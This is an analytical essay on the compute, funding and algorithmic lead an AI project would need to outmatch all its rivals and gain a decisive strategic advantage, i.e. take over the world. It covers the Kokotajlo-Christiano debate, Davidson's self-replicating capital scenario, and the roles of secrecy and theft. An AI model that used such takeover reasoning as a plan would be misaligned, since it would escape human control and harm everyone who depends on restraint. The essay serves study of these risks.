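# Whether an AI project must outmatch all rivals combined or only the next largest

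## The question and the two tests

Some writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fear that one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could take over the world. A project here is any actor that builds and runs frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) under one direction, such as a company, a state programme or an AI system acting for itself. If such a takeover is possible, the project would presumably need to be large relative to its rivals. Nearly every industry has a firm bigger than its next competitor, but a firm bigger than all its competitors combined is much rarer. In a 2019 exchange, people concerned with AI risk asked which of these leads a project would need, measuring size by computing power.

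A position that would let a project take over is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world ...", where "it" is the project. The other advantages could include money, territory and allies. A project can have this ability without using it. Bostrom's historical comparison is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened, or carried out, strikes on every other nuclear programme. It did neither, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It isn't obvious that the United States would have won such a war. Claiming that a project could take over doesn't mean predicting that it would, but it does mean that everyone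 else depends on the project's restraint.

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage doesn't mention size. A tiny group would have such an advantage if it had a weapon nobody could counter, while a much larger group might not have one if its rivals could still destroy its cities. Size comparisons are a rough proxy for this advantage, useful because we can make them.

### Bigger than each, or bigger than all

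Under the largest-rival test, the leader must outmatch the strongest single rival. Under the combined test, it must outmatch all its rivals together. In symbols, let L be the leader's share of whatever one is counting, and let R₁, R₂, … Rₙ be the rivals' shares, largest first. The leader passes the largest-rival test if

L > R₁

and the combined test if

L > R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

The shares add up to 100%, so the rivals' total is 100% − L, and the combined test is whether L > 50%. For computing power, that means having more than half of the world's total.

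In a hypothetical example, the leader has 40% of the computing power for AI and three rivals have 30%, 20% and 10%. The leader passes the largest-rival test, 40 against 30, but fails the combined test, 40 against 60. If its rivals' computing power stayed the same, the leader would have to increase its own by more than half, from 40 units to over 60, to pass the combined test.

Britain once adopted a standard that falls between the two. With the Naval Defence Act of 1889, the government adopted a "two-power standard", under which the Royal Navy should at least equal the next two navies combined (L ≥ R₁ + R₂), at the time those of France and Russia. The invented leader fails this test as well, 40 against 50. The standard rested on a political guess that two hostile powers might plausibly fight side by side, and the British did not think it worth paying for a fleet that could beat everyone at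 once. They also wanted the fleet to protect an island and its trade, whereas a project that meant to conquer its rivals might need a wider margin than one that only meant to survive them.

The number of rivals affects how much the choice of test matters. The tests are identical when there is only one rival, but they can give very different results when there are many small ones. A leader with 10% of the total, facing ninety rivals with 1% each, is ten times the size of any one of them but a ninth the size of all of them combined. The invented world lies between these extremes. If its three rivals keep their proportions of 3 to 2 to 1, the leader passes the largest-rival test with more than a third of the total, meets the two-power standard at about 45%, and passes the combined test above 50%.

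### Why compute is the usual measure

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) gives two reasons why more compute makes a project more powerful. The project can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which speeds up its research. It can also deploy more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces.

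A project's share of compute is a better guide to how many AI workers it can run than to how quickly it will extend its lead. Nine times the compute runs roughly nine times as many AI workers of the same quality, but research speed increases less because research is harder to divide. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held in the invented world, the leader's compute advantage of 40 to 30 would make its research only about 15% faster than the largest rival's.

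A lead in compute is also harder to lose suddenly than a lead in models. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the American lead in models overnight by stealing them or copying the secrets behind them, but nobody can copy a building full of chips. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips there are from sales figures, customs records and data centres' power use, while most of what goes on inside an AI company is harder for them to estimate.

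But the measure leaves out better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, and the capacity to replace chips or add to them. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese firm Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if China has no access to foreign memory chips. China is therefore further behind in production than its stock of chips suggests. A rival can't solve this just by spending more. A May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the whole buildout because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build (CNAS 2026).

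Energy gives a different result again. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at more than 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa about 14, and Latin America about 2. The total outside the United States is therefore roughly 55 gigawatts, and the numbers are rough enough to call this a tie on the combined test. They cover data centres of every kind, and most of the older ones were not built for AI. A country with spare power and buildings could gain ground quickly if it obtained chips. Without them it would have to wait, since *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips.

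A count of chips also leaves out talent, adoption, weapons and territory. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, although the United States attracts the most talented. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a Chinese strategy built around efficient models and wide adoption, in which compute matters less. Russia has very little AI compute but the world's largest stock of nuclear warheads, so a theory of world domination that ranked it by its chips would overlook part of its power.

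### Who holds the compute now

Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by comparing how many simple arithmetic operations they can perform per second. For example, one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models and less accurate for running them.

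The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at 9 to 1, while Epoch's shares imply about 7 to 1, and Segal gives 75% and 15% for large chip clusters in May 2025. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI thinks that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, but the top of that range is about 8% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. No plausible correction takes the American share below half, so the United States as a country passes both tests and also meets the two-power standard.

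The United States, however, is not a single project, because its chips belong to competing companies. Segal considers it an open question whether the firms or the state should govern AI. The American share would count as one project's share only if the US government, or someone else, put the companies under common direction. China might find that easier. If China pooled all its chips, it would have about a tenth of the world's compute, roughly what the largest American developer was using at the end of 2025.

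Among companies, the ranking depends on whether one counts the chips a firm owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or five million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft came second with a little under 3.5 million. But Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. The rest serves Google's search and advertising systems as well as its AI lab, Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own hardly any of the chips they use.

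The field is closer when chips are counted by use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The range for DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have led. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of the chips then in operation. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, so even a merger of all five would probably have failed the combined test.

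The table compares the real leaders with the invented one, in percent of the total. The OpenAI row assumes 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, which is Epoch AI's reference case.

| Leader | Its share | Largest rival | Next two together | All rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| United States (where chips end up) | 72 | 10 | at most 28 | 28 |
| Google (chips owned) | 25 | 17 | 30 | 75 |
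| OpenAI (chips used) | 11 | 10 | 17 | 89 |

Google passes the largest-rival test as an owner of compute, and OpenAI passes it as a user if the median estimates are right. Neither meets the two-power standard, let alone the combined test. OpenAI may not stay ahead. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly than Anthropic's, at about threefold a year. If compute followed spending at those rates, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in the spring of 2027.

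It is hard to say whether owning chips or using them should count for more in a question about world domination. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Normally the tenant decides what such chips do. In an open struggle, the owner could try to cut the tenant off, and the government of the country where the data centre stands could overrule them both. Use is probably the better guide to who will build the strongest AI next year, while ownership and location are probably better guides to who would still have the chips once others became frightened. By either measure, the leading company is far from holding half the world's compute. To reach half, Google would have to double its share of the chips owned, and OpenAI would have to increase its share of the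 chips in use three- to fivefold.

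## Whether one project could afford more compute than everyone else

A company with a tenth or a quarter of the world's compute could try to buy its way past half. Whether any project could pay for that became a point of dispute in the 2019 exchange, which began with Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, was responding to a view that people often credited to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano expected AI to change the world like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Others inferred that many projects would advance side by side and that none could take over. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This project would use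 everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. (He later concluded that one of the post's key arguments was flawed.)

Christiano replied that AI progress depends less on the insights of a few clever people than on compute, energy, data and other software. Kokotajlo asked if that meant one project would have more compute than the others and pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano took "the others" to mean all the other projects together, as in the combined test.

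### The argument from prices

Christiano supposes that compute, or whatever bundle of inputs it stands for, is about to let someone take over the world. Anything that powerful is very valuable, so buyers would bid up its price and manufacturers would make more. By the time compute could make a takeover possible, the world would already be spending a large share of its income on it. A project with more compute than everyone else combined would have to account for more than half of that spending.

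If the world spends a share s of its output on compute and everyone pays the same price, a project with a fraction f of the compute must spend f × s of world output. If s were 40%, a number chosen only for illustration, passing the combined test would cost more than 20% of world output a year, because it requires more than half the compute. That is about as much as the Chinese economy produces. The leader in the invented world, with 40% of the compute, would still spend 16%. No company today spends close to that much. Christiano said that an actor of this size would be a "coalition of states" rather than a project.

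Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any other single project. He gave the example of DeepMind, which he believed had the largest compute budget of any AI project at the time, though that budget was still a tiny fraction of the world's total.

Christiano had already considered this possibility. If a project with a small share of the world's compute could take over just because it was bigger than any other, economies of scale would have to be enormous. Investors could make a fortune by merging projects or putting all their money into one. In the invented world, the owners of the second and third projects could pool their 30% and 20% and overtake the leader's 40%. If nobody had done this, it would be a "really gigantic market failure". Christiano didn't rule that out, but he thought anyone who predicted such a failure should explain why it would happen. Kokotajlo said he wasn't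 sure whether he was predicting one.

Investors could see the opportunity and still be unable to take it, because competition law can block mergers, founders may refuse to work for each other, and governments won't let a strategic company merge with one from a hostile country. Prices also reflect only what buyers expect to gain. Shareholders can't count on dividends from an illegal conquest, and most chip buyers aren't planning one. Compute could therefore be cheap relative to the power it gives without anyone having misjudged its commercial value. But Christiano's argument is much harder to rebut if the same compute would also earn huge profits in ordinary business, because buyers would then bid up its price even if they had no interest in world domination.

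### Selling or hoarding

The two also disagreed about whether a project that wanted to win should sell its technology. Christiano thought it should, because sales would bring in money for more inventions and for the chips, energy and other companies' private technology it would need. A project that refused to sell would have less money than its ordinary competitors and would fall further behind them in compute every year. If its technology made it much more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products. Christiano made an exception for leaks and spying, since selling might give away the secrets on which the project's lead depended.

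Kokotajlo thought this was right in the long run but that the long run might not matter. DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company covered its losses of about a billion dollars a year. He expected that a leading project could run on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. Armed forces routinely keep their best technology to themselves, and so do some companies in very competitive industries. He also doubted that anyone could take over the world just by selling things, because the seller would eventually "get nationalized or taxed or copied".

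Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out a problem with relying on investors. If AI made the economy grow that quickly, at least a tenth of world output would presumably go into AI research and hardware, and even Google couldn't invest that much without making some short-term profit. Kokotajlo conceded much of this. In such a boom, the people who could afford to fund a project one year would be far poorer than those who could fund one the next.

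Suppose that in the invented world the leader hoards its technology and investors buy it another 20 units of compute each year, while the largest rival sells its technology and doubles its compute each year. The leader starts with 40 units and the rival with 30. After one year they both have 60, and after two years the rival has 120 and the leader 80. The leader's head start lasts only one year, so to benefit from hoarding, it would have to turn its secrets into a decisive advantage within that year.

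Wei Dai also suggested that a company could do both by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo described a version of this in a discussion under Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025). He imagined a company that sells "cash cow" products to buy raw materials and labour, then uses these to build industrial technology that it keeps for itself. It would sell its second-best AI and keep the best. This removes most of the conflict between earning money and keeping secrets, but only if the company's second-best AI is better than anything its rivals offer. Kokotajlo's example assumes that only one company has superintelligence. A company only slightly ahead would have to sell its best AI to keep its customers.

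### A project funded by taxes

Kokotajlo's other answer to the funding problem was that a government could fund the project. If publicly available AI made an economy grow very fast, a government could tax that economy and spend the revenue on a secret AI project. The project could use all the public discoveries as well as its own, and it would never need to sell anything. Its budget would grow with the economy, so its funders wouldn't become poor. Private companies outgrowing the project would also be less of a concern, because their taxes would help pay for it.

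A tax can also take compute away from rivals. The leader in the invented world needs more than 20 extra units to pass the combined test by growth alone, but it would also pass if a government moved just over 10 units to it from the rivals, about a sixth of what they have. This works only for rivals within the government's borders, however, and a foreign rival might well respond by starting a secret project of its own.

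Christiano thought it plausible that a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as economic and technological progress sped up. Kokotajlo thought a decisive strategic advantage significantly more likely if a state was involved than if the project was just a private company. They therefore agreed about major powers, but still disagreed about whether a company could do the same while it was a small part of the world economy.

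### One company against $400 trillion

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is mostly about countries. In the last part, Davidson applies the combined test to the whole economy, using numerical estimates to consider whether a single company could produce more than half of the world's output.

In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research and then improving its algorithms very quickly. It could protect this lead by buying the vast majority of AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because it can do more with each chip. The second possibility is a partial answer to Christiano. If better algorithms make a chip worth twice as much to one company as to anyone else, that company can outbid the others even if it wasn't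 a large part of the world economy beforehand, though it still needs to raise the money. Davidson also mentions lobbying for favourable regulation and sabotaging rivals.

The company would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, since AI would eventually do far more of it than people. But the economy also runs on physical capital, such as factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of it, which is four times the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, the usual ratio. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on physical capital would spend more on it than the US government does, but would buy only 0.25% of the total each year. It couldn't acquire more than half of the total by buying it, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

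Davidson supposes, generously, that the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital. Eight doublings would give it $256 trillion, which is too little, and nine would give it $512 trillion, which is enough. He also supposes that the company has nine months before a rival automates AI research and obtains a similar number of chips, so its capital would have to double every month.

Davidson thought this was unlikely. He estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. At that rate, nine doublings would take nine years, and $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, because industrial power on this scale could become military power. Even so, he called the scenario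 "surprisingly plausible". AI might speed up technology enough to make monthly doublings possible, and a company, being better coordinated than a country, could more easily turn down deals that earned money but helped others catch up.

A reader asked why the calculation used the growth rate just after AGI, when the company's AI would keep improving. Davidson explained that he had assumed people learn to make better machines mainly by making many of them. Once the rest of the world had AGI too, its larger stock of capital would let it make more machines than the company, learn more from making them, and so improve faster. But a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine. He decided that the race should instead start at the end of the software intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. By then the company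 would have far better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

The reader also noted that growth could start more slowly if it later sped up. If the doubling time shrank smoothly, halving over every three doublings, the company could fit nine doublings into nine months with an initial doubling time of about 2.4 months. By the end, its capital would be doubling every nine days.

Davidson's revised scenario has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of starting capital and robots that initially double in number every month. If the doubling never sped up, the company would have $16 trillion after six months. If it sped up at the rate the reader suggested, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. The result depends almost entirely on how fast the robots improve, which nobody can measure yet. Davidson still expected the company to fail, but with less confidence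 than before.

He later added an obstacle similar to Christiano's original point about trade. A company in a hurry would need the help of existing firms, such as ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could help its owner buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought that working around ASML would still take many months, and the company in his scenario has only about six months.

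### AI spending and fundraising in 2026

Christiano's argument implies that if investors knew compute was about to decide who rules the world, the world would be spending a large part of its income on it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) collects the 2026 capital spending forecasts of the four biggest spenders. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, or about 0.7% of world output, using Davidson's round figure of $100 trillion. Some of this money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the total leaves out other companies and China. Still, AI compute probably takes about 1% of world output. That is a lot for a young industry, but it isn't the large share Christiano had in mind.

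Amazon spends slightly more than its largest rival, but to outspend the other three together it would have to more than double its budget, to over $500 billion a year. That is about half a percent of world output and well under the US defence budget. A company would struggle to find this much, but a great power that cared enough could pay it. Money alone wouldn't be enough, though. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so a new buyer on this scale would largely be bidding for chips that others had hoped to buy.

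Investors haven't concentrated their money on one project either. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares. Google has its own frontier lab. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that Google and Amazon each already held more than $100 billion of Anthropic. These companies are buying stakes in a competitor or a customer while building their own data centres. They may doubt that the largest project will win everything, or they may believe it and want a share whoever wins. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) describes investors' fears of an AI bubble and a fall of more than 11% in the Nasdaq share index since early October. People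 who expected compute to decide the fate of the world within a few years would probably not be selling.

The flotation also bears on the choice between selling and hoarding. By the time it closed, Anthropic had raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That was over three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, which was $33.24 billion. Kokotajlo was right that investors would provide enormous sums, but they provided them to a company whose sales were growing extremely fast and which reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year. They probably would not have given as much to a company that planned to sell nothing.

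Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion. If its costs were similar and stayed the same, $119.5 billion would last it roughly seven quarters without sales. If costs grew fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending does, the money would run out in a little over nine months. Anthropic would no longer need the compute that now serves customers, so it could last somewhat longer, but investors' money alone does not seem enough for Kokotajlo's five years. Google could fund a secret project for much longer from its advertising profits.

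Selling also has risks. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay billions of dollars for compute, while its customers are free to leave at any time. A seller in this position has to keep its products competitive every month, which makes it hard to hold back its best work.

Kokotajlo's remark about paupers has held up well. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February (Quartz, 2026), $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion in November. The $38 billion that would have bought a tenth of the company in February would have bought about a fortieth in November.

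A company could now plausibly pay for the initial capital in Davidson's calculations. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts the big technology companies' combined spending at about what Davidson's first calculation assumed for one company. His revised version assumes $250 billion, which is only a little more than Amazon's capital budget for 2026. But that budget buys mainly data centres, which can't build copies of themselves, and the company would still lack the robots.

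Compute may not stay at 1% of world output for long. The four companies' spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. If, for illustration, it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10% of today's world output in a little over four years. Outspending everyone else combined would then cost more than 5% of world output, more than any country except the United States and China produces. Christiano's argument would be much stronger in that case than it is now. If AI that could help a project take over the world arrives sooner, while compute is still a small part of the economy, a rich state could afford more than half of all compute.

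## What a lead in algorithms does to the compute needed

A project that can't buy more than half of the world's chips could still try to get more out of the chips it has. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If the leader in the invented world found a way to do the same work with half as many operations, its 40 units of compute would do the work of 80, more than its rivals' combined 60.

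### Exchanging months for chips

Let s be the leader's share of the world's compute, and let H be the factor by which its algorithms are more efficient than everyone else's. The leader passes the combined test in effective compute if

s × H > 1 − s.

A project with 40% of the chips needs an H above 1.5. With 20% it needs an H above 4, and with 10%, above 9.

A lead in algorithms can also be measured by how long the rivals would take to reach the leader's present efficiency. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a lead of t years makes H equal to g^t, so the condition becomes

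s × g^t > 1 − s, or t > ln((1 − s)/s) / ln g.

If g is 6, a project with 40% of the chips needs a lead of about 2.7 months. A project with 20% needs about 9.3 months, and one with 10% needs about 14.7 months.

These figures apply when every rival is equally far behind. If instead the rival with 30 units is two months behind the leader, the one with 20 is six months behind and the one with 10 is a year behind, their chips are equivalent to about 22, 8 and 2 units at the leader's efficiency. The total is 32, so the leader passes with 40, even though its closest rival is only two months behind. If the three rivals shared their best algorithms, they would all be two months behind, with a total of about 45 units, and the leader would fail.

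Small leads in algorithms matter even more under the largest-rival test. The rival with 30 units of compute would overtake the leader with 40 if the rival's algorithms were just under two months ahead.

### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

The value of 6 for g comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

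C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The constant k measures how much capability extra training compute buys.

Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at any given time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

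Three model families are a small sample. The first two generations of Llama imply yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, while the third implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. If g were 1, algorithms wouldn't be improving and no lead in time would help. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms for their compute, which aren't always the most capable ones, and found a gain of about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The table shows how much the required lead depends on the estimate.

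| Leader's share of chips | Lead needed if g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 | g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months |
| 20% | 15.1 months | 9.3 months | 7.6 months | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 24.0 months | 14.7 months | 12.0 months | 7.1 months |

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that better algorithms make all of the leader's chips more productive. But the sixfold estimate is about training, and the compute needed to run a model doesn't necessarily fall by as much. A project trying to take over the world would presumably use many of its chips to run AI workers. If the efficiency gain applied to only half of the leader's chips, a leader with 40% would need to be 4.6 months ahead instead of 2.7.

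The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues assume that it doesn't, because they lacked the data to test this. In an example with made-up numbers from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. A project too small for large runs would get little from such a method, whether it invented the method or stole it from a rival.

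It is also unclear how much power a given amount of effective compute provides. Ho and colleagues link their capability scale to how long people would need for the tasks that a model can complete. By their conversion, 2.7 months of algorithmic progress lets a model with the same training compute handle tasks about 28% longer. That is enough for the leader with 40% to pass the combined test, but it is hard to believe it would be enough to conquer the world. Even the 14.7 months that a project with 10% needs would only make the tasks about four times as long. Such a lead might still be decisive if it took the project past some important threshold, such as being able to get through every rival's computer security, but we can't work out from the formula whether it would.

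Finally, the formula assumes that the leader's discoveries stay secret. If rivals learn of each discovery three months after the leader makes it, the lead is three months, no matter how long the leader has been ahead.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated the necessary lead from military history, without using shares of compute. He thought that at several points in the last 300 years the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he gave Germany in 1939 about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of around 1910. So a country 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could have conquered them. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

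That range makes a very large difference to effective compute. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a lead of 0.3 years multiplies the leader's effective compute by 1.7, so the leader would still need 37% of the world's chips to exceed all its rivals combined. A lead of three years multiplies it by 216, so half a percent of the chips would be enough.

Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also used a simple model in which each project draws on all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret discoveries makes the fastest progress, so its lead over the next project keeps growing, even if the rest of the world discovers more in total.

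He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, but the time its rival needs to catch up stays the same. He compares them to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach the motorway.

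The lead in time shrinks if most progress is public. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public sources. He compares this to two cars, where 90% of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally. The leading car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds falls dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead while the world speeds up tenfold would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

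Suppose the stock of ideas grows exponentially and the rival eventually has everything except the 10% that the leader found and kept secret. To catch up, the rival's stock then has to grow by a ninth, which takes about 1.8 months if the stock doubles every year and about nine days if it doubles every two months.

But a shorter lead in time isn't necessarily less powerful. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas instead. He said "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The effective-compute formula supports the reader's suggestion, because only the efficiency factor H matters in it. If progress speeds up and the leader's lead in time shrinks in proportion, g^t stays the same. The leader is then no worse off than before, but it also doesn't gain power automatically as the world speeds up, and the original argument depended on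 that gain.

Another reader pointed out that if technology speeds up but people can't steal secrets any faster, a project can collect more secrets before each leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than during earlier accelerations.

He also guessed, without deriving the figure, that if 30% of the strategically relevant research took place in one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that "would probably be enough". In the example above, a leader that kept 30% of all ideas secret would have 1.43 times as many ideas as its rivals. If efficiency were proportional to the number of ideas, the leader with 40% of the chips would have the equivalent of 57 units of compute against its rivals' combined 60, slightly too few to outmatch them. For 30%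 to be enough in this case, the secret ideas would have to be worth more than the public ones, or the company would need some advantage besides effective compute.

### How far apart the developers are

The gaps between leading developers' public models have been much smaller than the lead a developer would need to outweigh all its rivals combined. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten most capable models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the gap was equal to a little over four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 2.51. Even if that whole difference came from better algorithms rather than more training compute, it would imply an efficiency factor of 2.3. OpenAI, with about 11% of the world's chips in use, would need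 a factor of about 8 to outweigh everyone else. Google would need a factor of 3 if it could use all the chips it owns.

The true gaps could be larger, because companies have internal models that are better than the ones they sell. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), says the recent acceleration is visible only when these unreleased models are counted (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). A project that withheld its best work would be further ahead than it looked.

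Chinese developers are some months behind the American frontier, but they make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models limit how far ahead a leader can get, since even a project with no research of its own can use them. If the best open-weight model were six months behind the leader, the leader could be at most about 2.4 times as efficient as any rival, and it would need at least 29% of the world's chips to outweigh all its rivals combined. This limit is weaker for training models than for running them, because downloading a model doesn't reveal how to train a better one.

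Rivals can also copy a model that they can't download. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model, which a company that sells its AI gives to its customers. The leader can therefore lose much of its lead in capability even if it hides its training methods. But the copier mostly learns what the leader's model can already do, so it would need its own discoveries to get ahead. If the leader sold only its second-best model, rivals would be copying that one. Distillation also distorts measurements of progress, because the copy seems to have needed very little compute, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

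Stealing the methods themselves would be more damaging. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could keep accumulating better algorithms while an agreement prevented them from training stronger models. Others could steal these algorithms, or learn of them through leaks, and advance quickly. A project that holds back its methods to surprise its rivals runs the same risk, and the more methods it holds back, the more it loses in a single theft.

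### How little compute a frontier model can take

Anthropic's recent figures suggest that such a thief wouldn't need many chips. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An Anthropic co-founder clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov notes in the same discussion that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

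An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision normally used in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have done this in two and a half days. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents, well under 1% of the world's total, would need about a month.

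So a small project that knew the right methods could train a model close to the frontier. This makes leaks more dangerous to a leader and means a small share of compute doesn't rule a project out at the start. The leader could still run far more copies of its model. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding good methods takes many experiments besides the final training run.

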